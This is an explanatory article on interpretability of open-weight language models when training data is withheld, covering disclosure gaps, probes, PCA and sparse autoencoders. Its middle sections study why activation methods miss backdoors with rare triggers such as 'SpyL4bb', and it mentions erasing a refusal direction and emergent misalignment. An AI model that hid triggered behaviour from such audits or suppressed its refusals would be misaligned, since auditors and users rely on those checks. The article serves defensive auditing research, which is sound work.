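# Interpreting open-weight language models without their training data

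## What an open-weight release leaves out

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. The result depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. During training, the model predicts a vast body of text, called the training data or corpus, piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next predictions slightly better. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the model between input and prediction. Some people do it as basic science, while auditors do it to look for behaviour that the developer did not intend or did not mention.

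Many developers publish their models' weights, but far fewer publish the training data. Someone who downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models can run it, alter it and record every number it computes, but doesn't get the text it was trained on. Most interpretability methods run text through a model and examine the resulting numbers. Without the training text, researchers have to choose other text, and their choice affects what they can find.

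### The parts of a release

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with at least the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | Run the model; read or edit its parameters |
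| Tokenizer | The rule that cuts text into units | Turn text into the model's input |
| Architecture | The plan of the network: how many layers, how wide, how they connect | Turn a file of numbers into a working program |
| Base model | The model after its main training and before its developer tunes it into an assistant | Compare the model before and after tuning |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights from earlier points in training | Find out when a behaviour appeared |
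| Training code | The programs and settings behind the training run | Repeat the training, or a changed version of it |
| Pretraining data | The large general corpus, often trillions of units of text | Sample from it, or search it for the source of a fact |
| Fine-tuning data | A smaller, later dataset, such as example conversations | See what the developer tried to instil |

An open-weight model comes with its weights, tokenizer and architecture, whatever else the developer includes. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. "Open source" is a less clear label, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, asks for "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data rather than the data itself.

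Olmo 3 is a current example of a fully open family. The American nonprofit Ai2 (2025) released it in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights, together with all of Dolma 3, its 5.9-trillion-token dataset. The Olmo series also comes with training code, intermediate checkpoints and logs, according to AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026). Michaelov and colleagues put Hugging Face's SmolLM in the same class, along with Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI built for studying how models develop.

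According to the European Open Source AI Index, a database with Dutch public funding, very little about Meta's Llama models is open apart from the weights, "the most inscrutable component".

Many releases disclose only some of their training data. NVIDIA publishes fine-tuning datasets and recipes for its Nemotron models. Ai2's Tülu comes with its fine-tuning data, but Ai2 built it on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining corpus Meta has not released. For this reason, the European Open Source AI Index records data for the base model and the end-user model separately. Its entry for GPT OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, lists the base model as "unspecified", so anyone who wants to compare that model before and after tuning has no base model to start from.

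### How common the gap is

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) tracks downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose developers had named their training data and made it available. That share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and about 39% in 2025. Over the same period, the share going to models with no information about their training data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

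These numbers come from the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025, which gave 2,875 models and about half of all downloads. Trained annotators read the documentation for each one. A model counted as "disclosed: available" only if its developer had named the datasets and all the main ones were public. The percentages therefore describe what people download and give little information about the long tail of the roughly two million models on the site.

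Two features of the method affect how well the figures apply to language models. First, the sample includes every kind of model, and text generators made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. In the early years most downloads went to small text-encoding models such as Google's BERT, which came from a more academic culture, so part of the fall probably reflects a change in what people download rather than developers becoming less willing to disclose data. Second, the annotators judged models adapted from earlier ones on the adaptation data alone. A version of Llama that a hobbyist tuned on a public dataset therefore counts as having available data, though nobody outside Meta can see the pretraining corpus. The same rule can also undercount disclosure, since a version of BERT with no note on its tuning data counts as undisclosed even though BERT's own corpus is public. People interpreting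 modern language models will meet the Llama case more often, so 39% is probably too high an estimate of how often they can consult the whole corpus.

For language models alone, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 942 million cumulative downloads for Qwen by March 2026, against 476 million for Llama, and found that 69% of new adaptations in February 2026 started from a Qwen model (*The ATOM Report*). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes three influential open developers, Alibaba (Qwen), Meta (Llama) and DeepSeek, as "quite opaque". It also reports a yearly index that scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 scoring used some new criteria. Of the 13 companies scored, only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. Ai2 was not included because it is a nonprofit.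 AI World found in July 2026 that many open-weight releases still include only the weights, but gave no percentage.

### Why developers keep the data back

Competition is the reason researchers mention most for withholding training data. Michaelov and colleagues link the growing scarcity of information to models' shift from research artefacts to competing products, and Longpre and colleagues expect the incentive to withhold to grow with the models' commercial value. Anyone can crawl the web, but a company's methods for filtering the data and the proportions in which it mixes the results are much harder to copy. EU regulators treat these details as trade secrets.

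Developers also have legal reasons to withhold training data. Some of the text may be licensed books or users' conversations, which a developer often has no right to republish. A public list of sources would also help anyone considering a lawsuit. The evidence that this risk influences developers is circumstantial. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that none of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training appeared in the companies' official disclosures. Developers seldom explain their reasons, and the Open Source Initiative complains in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that outsiders don't know what a developer has withheld or why.

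### What the EU's public summary adds

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of open-source models are not exempt. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes the form for the summary.

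The required disclosure about training data gives an interpreter some useful facts, at least on paper. The provider must name the languages in the data, the large public datasets, its web crawlers, and any marketed models that generated synthetic training text. It must also give the date of the latest material, the period in which the crawlers ran, and the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by volume of content, though smaller firms can list fewer domains.

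The template deliberately leaves out the exact mix of data. Providers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Dolma 3 would fall in the middle range, and so would a corpus five thousand times smaller. For text under commercial licence, the provider states only that such deals exist and what type of content they cover. Nobody has to list individual works. If another company modifies a model enough to become its provider, that company reports only the data it added. A researcher could therefore learn from a complete form that a corpus contained web pages, source code and Polish legal documents, but not whether code made up 2% or 40% of it.

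Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. By early August, when enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which dated version, so nobody can work out which pages were included.

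The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models, including GPT OSS, that the lab judges should have a summary but don't. The lab graded DeepSeek-V4's summary D+ for both transparency and usefulness, and gave the Swiss model Apertus an A and an A+. None of the 80 summaries is from Alibaba, which makes the most downloaded model family.

### From a sentence to activations

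Tracing the sentence *She sat on the river bank* through a model helps show what the missing training text would have been useful for.

The tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, the units the model works with. Common words usually get one token each and rare words get several, so this sentence becomes six tokens. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. At this stage the vector for "bank" is the same as it would be in a sentence about mortgages.

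The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, say 32 of them. In the usual design each layer has two parts. An attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. If h is the vector for "bank" on its way into a layer, a is what the attention part contributes and m is what the feed-forward part contributes, the vector that leaves the layer is

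h′ = h + a + m

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Somewhere in the early layers, attention brings information from "river" into the stream at "bank", and from then on the vector differs from the one in the mortgage sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at "bank" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a full stop would get a high probability.

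An activation is any vector the model computes inside a layer for a given token. Our sentence produces 192 of them in the residual stream alone, one per token per layer. The weights are the same for every sentence, but activations exist only while the model is processing text. A download therefore includes all the weights but no activations, which researchers have to produce by running sentences through the model.

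Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the model separates river banks from the financial kind. One way is a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. The researcher collects a few hundred sentences of each sort, records the activation at "bank" in, say, layer 15, and fits a vector w and a number b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for rivers and near 0 for money. Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on sentences that played no part in the fitting, the distinction is present in layer 15 in an easily readable form. Whether the model makes any use of it there is a separate question, which the probe can't settle.

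A probe only finds what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ c + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of directions d, and c is a fixed offset. Each strength s is zero or positive, and for any one token nearly all of them are zero. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which favours using few directions for each activation. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on each token, is called a latent. Training does not name the latents, so a researcher names each one by reading the passages where it is strongest. If those passages describe riversides and lake shores, the researcher might name it "land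 beside water".

### Four uses of text, and the one that needs the original

The work described above uses text for several purposes, each with different requirements. The most basic is producing activations, which doesn't require the original corpus. Any text will do, including a tax form or random characters, because the model computes activations for whatever tokens it receives. But the researcher then learns how the model handles that particular text.

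Fitting an interpretability tool requires data. A probe needs labelled examples, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs a lot of text, often billions of tokens. This data doesn't have to come from the model's training corpus, but the fitted parameters depend on the sample. For example, an SAE trained on text that contains no Finnish has no training signal for learning a direction for anything specific to Finnish.

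The next step is to interpret what the tool has found. A label such as "land beside water" summarizes what a latent responded to in the passages the researcher searched. If those passages came only from geography textbooks, a latent that also responds to the edges of a printed page would get the same label. These passages, too, can come from anywhere, but the label's accuracy depends on how varied they are.

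Of the four uses, only tracing behaviour to its source strictly needs the original corpus, or at least the relevant part of it. Tracing includes finding out whether the model saw a particular sentence in training, which documents taught it a false claim about a drug, or whether a correct answer is recall or reasoning. Influence functions, one tool for this, estimate how much each training document contributed to a given output, so they require the documents. Searching some other collection can show that a sentence exists on the web, but not that the developer trained on it. For the other three uses, the corpus would still be the natural benchmark, since it would show researchers what a representative sample looks like.

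Michaelov and colleagues go through the purposes for which scientists use language models and ask whether closed models (which outsiders can reach only through something like a chat window) and open-weight models are good enough for each. For mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, they answer "no" for closed models and "sometimes" for open-weight models.

Open weights remove several obstacles to studying hosted models. A downloaded file stays the same, whereas a company can change a hosted model without notice. Researchers can run the downloaded model without the hidden instructions, filters and search tools that make it hard to tell whether a product's behaviour comes from the model. They can also inspect its internal states and its full set of output probabilities, whereas a chat window returns only text.

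A model's weights don't include its training history. Answering questions about the role of training data may require the data, checkpoints, gradients (the signals that adjust the weights during training) or some combination of these, and several training runs from different random starting points would make the answers more reliable. Michaelov and colleagues also note that a model may do well on test questions from memory if those questions were in its training corpus, and nobody can rule this out without the corpus.

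The paper argues from definitions and earlier findings, without new experiments, and its "sometimes" depends partly on a broad definition of interpretability, which includes attributing behaviour to training data as well as using probes and analysing individual neurons. Without attribution, its framework raises few objections to working from weights alone. The paper also cautions that even fully open models cannot guarantee that a researcher picks relevant test data. This is a serious concern for methods built on activations, because the vector at "bank" is a real measurement in any sentence, but how well it represents the model's behaviour elsewhere depends on the sentences chosen.

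## What activation-based methods assume about their data

A backdoor is about the hardest thing for an activation-based method to find. It is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An auditor who downloads a backdoored model has the weights that produce the behaviour, but could run ordinary text through them for months without it showing up in any activation. Most of what interpreters look for is more common, though how common it has to be for a method to find it depends on the method.

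### Probes and their examples

A supervised probe needs labelled examples. Collecting them takes an afternoon for the two senses of "bank", but an auditor cannot write positive examples for an unknown backdoor without knowing its trigger.

The positive and negative examples should also differ in little besides the property. If all the river sentences come from travel guides and all the money sentences come from newspapers, a probe can reach high accuracy by distinguishing travel writing from news. Testing it on sentences from the same two sources won't reveal the mistake.

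*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) measured how well probes carry over from one dataset to another. The probes were meant to detect whether Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model, has the information it needs to answer a question. Linear probes fitted on about 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, correctly classified about 90% of held-out SQuAD questions. They also did well on equations, some of which contained an undefined variable, but badly on questions about the age of a person who was either a film star or a stranger.

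Fitting the probe on BoolQ, a different dataset of yes/no questions, made many of the results considerably worse. BoolQ's developers had created the unanswerable examples by pairing each question with a passage from a similar example, so the dataset contained only one kind of unanswerable question. The labels were correct, but the examples were so narrow that "unanswerable" did not describe what the probe had learned.

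### How common a shift must be for PCA to show it

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers usually inspect the first few directions, called the leading components, and hope that one corresponds to something they care about.

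A short calculation gives the conditions under which that works for a rare behaviour. Let z be the activation a prompt would have without the behaviour, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of z, which records how much ordinary activations vary in every direction. A fraction ε of prompts show the behaviour, and in those prompts the activation shifts by a fixed vector δ. So

h = z + bδ

where b is 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. A variable of this kind has variance ε(1−ε). If b is independent of z, the variances add, and the covariance of h is

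Cov(h) = Σ + ε(1−ε)δδᵀ

The new term adds variance along δ and in no direction at right angles to it. The amount it adds is ε(1−ε)‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. Suppose δ is orthogonal to the existing leading component and ordinary text hardly varies along δ at all. Then δ becomes the leading direction only if

ε(1−ε)‖δ‖² > λ

where λ is the largest variance that was there before. (If ordinary text does vary along δ, that variance counts towards the total and lowers the bar somewhat.)

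If ‖δ‖² = 100 and λ = 10, the condition becomes ε(1−ε) > 0.1, which requires ε > 0.113, so more than 11% of the prompts have to show the behaviour. This is a large shift. Its length is 10, while ordinary prompts have a standard deviation of about 3.2 along the leading component, so anyone who knew δ could pick out the affected prompts almost perfectly by measuring along it. But at ε = 1% the shift adds a variance of only 0.99, which places its direction below every component with a variance above 1. A researcher might reach it by going through hundreds of components, but would still need some way to recognise it.

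In this example, any shift with ‖δ‖² below 40 ranks below the existing leading component, even if half the prompts show it, because ε(1−ε) is at most a quarter.

Clustering has nearly the same problem. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, places a fixed number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each activation to its nearest centre. Giving the affected prompts their own centre reduces the average squared distance by ε(1−ε)‖δ‖², the same quantity as before. Using that centre to split the ordinary prompts in half along their leading component instead reduces it by about 0.64λ, if they are normally distributed in that direction. With two centres and the same numbers as above, the behaviour must appear in roughly 7% of prompts before separating it gives the larger reduction.

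### A poisoned model with 313 triggered prompts, then 10

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) ran PCA on activations from a model with a known backdoor, recorded at the point where the model begins its reply. The organisers of a public competition had trained the model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The clean prompts were 313 harmful requests and 313 harmless ones that GPT-4.1 wrote with similar syntax.

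When they added 313 harmful prompts containing the trigger, PCA separated the triggered prompts from the rest. With only 10 such prompts, it failed.

The covariance formula explains this result. In the first run, a third of the prompts are triggered, so ε(1−ε) is 0.22. In the second, only 10 of 636 are, or 1.6%, so ε(1−ε) is 0.015 and the same shift contributes about 14 times less variance. About half of the prompts in the second run are harmful and half are harmless, which gives that contrast a factor of 0.25, the highest possible. For shifts of equal length, the harmful–harmless direction therefore contributes about 16 times as much variance as the trigger direction, purely because of the mix of prompts the researchers chose. Even 1.6% is a higher share than an auditor looking for a secret trigger would have in practice, because they would expect a sample of ordinary text to contain no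 triggered prompts.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried probes that need no examples of the backdoor, following a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2024 for catching models with hidden triggers. The method runs two sentences that contrast in a relevant way through the model and uses the difference between their activations as the probe's direction. One pair contrasted cheerful words with curse words, and the other contrasted something the model usually says with something it usually doesn't. These probes separated harmful from harmless prompts, but separated triggered from untriggered ones only imperfectly. A direction that Zhong and Raghunathan computed from the model's weights separated triggered from untriggered prompts cleanly.

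The comparison covers one model and two pairs of sentences, so it is too small to show how often contrast probes fail. It does show that they depend on the researcher guessing how the model represents the behaviour internally, even though the researcher no longer has to supply the trigger. Here "harmful" was a reasonable guess, but its direction was different from the behaviour's.

### How an SAE's loss treats a rare concept

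A sparse autoencoder can learn a latent for a concept even when other directions in the data vary more, because it doesn't have to rank directions by variance. But its dictionary is finite, and training fills it with the latents that reduce the loss most.

Let β be the weight that the loss gives to the penalty on the latents' strengths, relative to the squared error. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length L to the activation on a fraction ε of tokens, and no existing latent points in that direction. Without a latent of its own, the concept leaves a squared error of L² every time it appears. A latent that fires with strength s reduces the error to (L − s)² but incurs a penalty of βs. The total is smallest at s = L − β/2. Subtracting it from L² gives a saving of (L − β/2)² per appearance, provided that L exceeds β/2. Averaged over all tokens, the saving is

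ε(L − β/2)²

When β = 2, a strong but rare concept with L = 10 that appears once in a million tokens saves an average of 0.000081 per token. A faint but common concept with L = 2 that appears on a tenth of all tokens saves 0.1, over 1,200 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one, the faint concept gets the latent. The strong concept would need to appear about once in 810 tokens to save as much.

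That is still far below the 11% that PCA needed for a shift of the same length. A larger dictionary lowers the threshold further because it has more latents left after representing the common concepts. Some SAEs cap the number of active latents instead of penalising their strengths, which changes the formula, but the saving is still proportional to ε.

A latent also has to learn its direction, which takes longer the less often it fires. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) calculate the slowdown in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. For an isolated concept, the average training update is proportional to the concept's frequency. Suppose concept frequencies fall off roughly as word frequencies do, so that the tenth most common concept appears a tenth as often as the first. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, plain gradient descent then takes at least 16,384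 times as long to correct the slowest-learning direction as the fastest. Adam, an optimiser many SAE developers use, adjusts the step size for each parameter and, under simplifying assumptions, reduces that minimum to 128 times.

Vafaii and colleagues propose rescaling the updates to cancel out the effect of frequency. On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, their model detected the rarest quarter better than all the SAEs they compared it with. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, it needed about 6 million tokens to match the accuracy of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on 8 billion, at detecting concepts with a single latent. The language-model tests didn't measure rare concepts separately, so the evidence that the method recovers them comes from the synthetic data.

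Better training can help an SAE learn a concept from a few examples, but the concept has to appear in the data. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would turn up about eight times in a training run of Gemma Scope's size, and a secret trigger would probably not appear at all. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts, which it calls "tail concepts", in a particular domain. This helps an interpreter who already knows which domain to worry about.

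### Detecting something rare with a tool you already have

A concept can be rare in the text a researcher uses to fit a tool, or in the text the researcher later applies the tool to. Much of the published evidence about rarity concerns the second case, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence about the first.

The main example is Stanford NLP's *AxBench*, a benchmark that scores methods on detecting 500 concepts in short passages written by a language model. For each concept, the basic test has about 72 passages, half of them positive, meaning they contain the concept. A second test adds 3,600 negative passages, which lowers the share of positives to about 1%. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged passages that are positive) and recall (the share of positive passages that the method flags).

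| Model and layer | SAE, balanced → 1% | PCA, balanced → 1% | Supervised probe, balanced → 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.765 → 0.281 | 0.770 → 0.163 | 0.908 → 0.675 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.776 → 0.322 | 0.749 → 0.133 | 0.915 → 0.689 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.702 → 0.239 | 0.695 → 0.038 | 0.908 → 0.728 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.715 → 0.272 | 0.735 → 0.120 | 0.906 → 0.676 |

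Zhong and Raghunathan argue that these methods struggle when positive examples are scarce, and cite as evidence the third row, where the SAE drops from 0.702 to 0.239 and PCA from 0.695 to 0.038. The figures are correct, though that row has the lowest SAE and PCA scores of the four. More importantly, Stanford NLP used the same SAE, PCA direction and probe in both tests, and only added more negative passages to the second.

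Adding negatives to a test can by itself sharply lower an F1 score. A detector that catches 30 of 36 positives and wrongly flags one negative in ten would raise three or four false alarms on a balanced test and score 0.86. With 3,600 more negatives, it would raise about 364 false alarms and score 0.14. AxBench sets each method's threshold separately for each test, which reduces the drop but can't prevent it.

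The balanced scores also make weak detectors look better than they are. A detector that flags every passage gets an F1 of 0.667 when half the passages are positive, and about 0.02 when 1% are. The SAE at 0.702 and PCA at 0.695 were therefore only slightly better than flagging everything, which became clear on the harder test. The supervised probe had a much higher balanced score and kept most of it on the harder test.

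The SAE did so badly in large part because the benchmark chose latents by their published labels. Another version of the test used labelled examples to choose the latent that best tracked each concept, and the average score over the four settings rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This score is how often a positive passage ranks above a negative one, with 0.5 being chance. So the dictionary usually did contain a latent that tracked the concept, but the concept's label was on a different latent. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found a similar improvement from using supervision to select and label latents for steering, which means strengthening a latent to change what the model writes.

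The AxBench result shows why false alarms are a risk for auditors. An auditor who monitors real traffic for something that happens once in a thousand conversations needs a detector with a very low false-positive rate, however much text was used to fit it. The covariance calculation, the SAE loss and the poisoned model provide the evidence that rarity hurts the fitting itself.

### Labels from the strongest examples

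Researchers usually name a unit (a single number in an activation or an SAE latent) based on the passages that activate it most strongly. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The strongest passages can suggest such a concept, but confirming it would require text that covers everything else the unit responds to.

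*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that labelling a neuron from a single dataset can produce a confident but wrong label. The base version of BERT represents each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and the paper treated each number in the final layer's vector as a neuron. On a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On a set of Wikipedia passages, the same neuron's top sentences began with dates and described historical events. On novels, they described characters taking out documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

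Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that most strongly activated a randomly chosen neuron or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Arbitrary directions in the 768-dimensional space produced patterns as often as neurons did, which suggests that finding a pattern was not evidence that the model used that direction.

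Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different part of the space for each dataset. Second, sentences close together in that space tend to resemble each other, so the most extreme ones nearly always have something in common. Third, some people see patterns more readily than others. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

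Having the original training data protects against the illusion only if the researcher samples all of it. BERT's developers trained it on Wikipedia and a collection of novels, the same kinds of text as three of the four datasets. A researcher who had the whole corpus but searched only the Wikipedia part would have been misled just as badly.

Two 2023 papers interpret the result differently. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* attributes to Bolukbasi and colleagues the conclusion that none of the patterns reflects what a neuron encodes. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, a survey, stresses that some meaningful directions remain. The original numbers support the survey, because some of the patterns found in one dataset held in all four, though most did not. For each neuron and each of 915 words, Bolukbasi's team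 checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset and for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

BERT is an old model, and the study used one vector per sentence and raw neurons. SAE training favors directions that are inactive on most tokens, which should produce cleaner units. The figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron therefore doesn't apply to SAE latents, though the dependence on the dataset does, at least partly. When Heindrich and colleagues used SQuAD to search Gemma 2's SAE latents for answerability, the best ones reached about 80% accuracy on SQuAD but did poorly on BoolQ. At an earlier layer, the dictionary contained good latents for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the SQuAD search had picked out different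 ones. Combining several of the SQuAD latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

Rare concepts are harder to match because the text may have too few examples to show whether a match is right. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents in image models to attributes of birds. None of the four images retrieved for the rare attribute "purple underparts" showed a bird with that attribute. The paper also found that even an untrained SAE gets better matching scores as its dictionary grows from 128 to 4,096 latents, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that fits by chance. An interpreter who searches 131,000 latents for the best match to ten examples will certainly find one, even if no latent represents the concept.

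### Whether any substitute text can be enough

Zhong and Raghunathan claim that a proxy dataset of substitute text will miss unknown backdoors and anomalous inputs "no matter how large and diverse" it is. Whether they are right depends on what the auditor is looking for.

Ordinary text almost certainly won't contain a model's secret trigger. One tested model has the trigger "SpyL4bb". There are about 3.5 trillion case-sensitive strings of seven letters and digits, and ordinary text contains few arbitrary strings. Adding another trillion tokens of web pages would barely change the odds of including the right one. Even if the trigger appeared once, that example would contribute almost nothing to a covariance matrix or to an SAE's loss. The trigger would also have to appear in a harmful request to change the model's reply.

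Their claim that an SAE can't have a backdoor latent without "a sizable fraction of backdoor activations" is slightly too strong. The loss calculation shows that an SAE can learn a latent for a strong shift that occurs in well under 1% of activations, so the fraction must be above zero but needn't be sizable. A backdoor might also work by switching on directions that the model uses for other purposes, such as complying with a request. An SAE trained without any examples of the trigger could then still have latents for part of the backdoor's effect, but an auditor would see the backdoor activate them only on a prompt that contained the trigger.

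Other triggers are ordinary. In some of the models in the same study, the backdoor responds to "OpenAI", to "2024" or to a line giving the current year. According to the study, the first two are common in the public chat logs it used as normal traffic. A large and diverse dataset would contain these triggers many times, but it would be hard to notice that they matter.

The claim is weak for common behaviour. Public text that makes a chat model refuse requests, switch languages, apologise or write code is easy to find. An SAE may still lack a good latent for refusal if its developers trained it on a base model's web pages, but that problem comes from a poor choice of text, and chat logs can fix it. A researcher can study how a model handles French verbs almost as well without the French text from its training corpus.

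Some behaviours fall between these cases because ordinary text could elicit them but usually doesn't. Examples include a slant on one politician, bad advice about one drug, or flattery of one company. In a general sample of web text, perhaps one document in a million mentions the drug, which is too few for PCA to detect the behaviour and may be too few for an SAE. A few hundred questions about the drug would reveal the behaviour, but without the fine-tuning data the auditor has no reason to ask them.

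Analyzing the weights removes only some of this dependence. Zhong and Raghunathan's method finds candidate directions without any text, but they acknowledge that in an open-ended audit it can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the text they run through the model.

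## Choosing substitute text for a sparse autoencoder

Someone who wants a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for an open-weight model can train one or use one that someone else has trained. Training one without the original corpus means choosing text, formatting it as the model expects, deciding how much of it to use and how many latents to fit, and testing the result on the domain of interest. With an existing SAE, someone else has made the earlier decisions, but the user still needs to test it on their own domain.

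### The text behind existing SAEs

A model's developer can sample SAE training text from the pretraining corpus. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They applied it to the finished chat model to learn why fine-tuning on bad advice about a topic such as car maintenance makes the model malicious in general. The SAE had a latent for toxic characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned versions.

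Google's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, but trained them on text from the distribution of Gemma 1's pretraining data. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), released in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), used Gemma 3's own distribution. The earlier SAEs for chat models were trained on pretraining documents formatted as conversations, whereas the new ones start as base-model SAEs and get further training on Gemma's own replies to public chat prompts.

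Alibaba's Qwen team released sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models in May 2026. *Qwen-Scope* describes their training text only as "in-house pretraining data". These autoencoders are as close as an outsider can get to Qwen's corpus, but a missing latent is hard to interpret without seeing the text. The corpus may have lacked the concept, the sample used for training may have missed it, or the dictionary may have been too small to include it.

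Outsiders who train their own SAEs mostly use a handful of public datasets. The Pile is an 800-gigabyte mixture of web pages, books, code and papers. FineWeb is filtered web text, and SlimPajama is another pretraining mixture. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between users and various chatbots.

| Language model | Who trained the SAEs | Training text | Can others get the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
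| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Part of GPT-4o's pretraining data | No |
| Gemma 2 | Google | Gemma 1's pretraining distribution | No |
| Gemma 3, base | Google | Gemma 3's pretraining distribution | No |
| Gemma 3, chat | Google | The same, then Gemma's replies to public prompts | Only the prompts |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | In-house pretraining data | No |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Outside researchers | The Pile or LMSYS-Chat-1M | Yes |
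| Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Outside researchers | SlimPajama or LMSYS-Chat-1M | Yes |
| Gemma 2, Pythia, Qwen3 | Outside researchers | FineWeb | Yes |

### Web text against chats

The best evidence that the choice matters comes from a 2024 experiment on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small model. The experimenters trained two SAEs on activations from the middle of the network, with identical settings. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, one using The Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M. The experimenters put both datasets in Qwen's chat format, so text from The Pile looked like a user's message.

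| Training text | Test text | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.16% | 0.390 |
| The Pile | Chats | 75 | 75.42% | 0.502 |
| Chats | The Pile | 71 | 74.15% | 0.616 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.81% | 0.280 |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The increase in loss is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Each SAE did better on its own kind of text, by about six points of explained variance. From these scores alone, a researcher might well decide the web-text SAE was good enough for chats.

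The difference was much larger for refusal. Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Erasing it stops refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. To estimate the direction, researchers take the mean activation at the end of harmful instructions and subtract the mean at the end of harmless ones. An SAE that has captured refusal well should reconstruct this direction from a few latents.

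The experimenters ranked each SAE's latents by how differently they fired on the two kinds of instructions, then fitted a weighted sum of the top few to the refusal direction. With the web-text SAE, they needed more than 32 latents to approximate that direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

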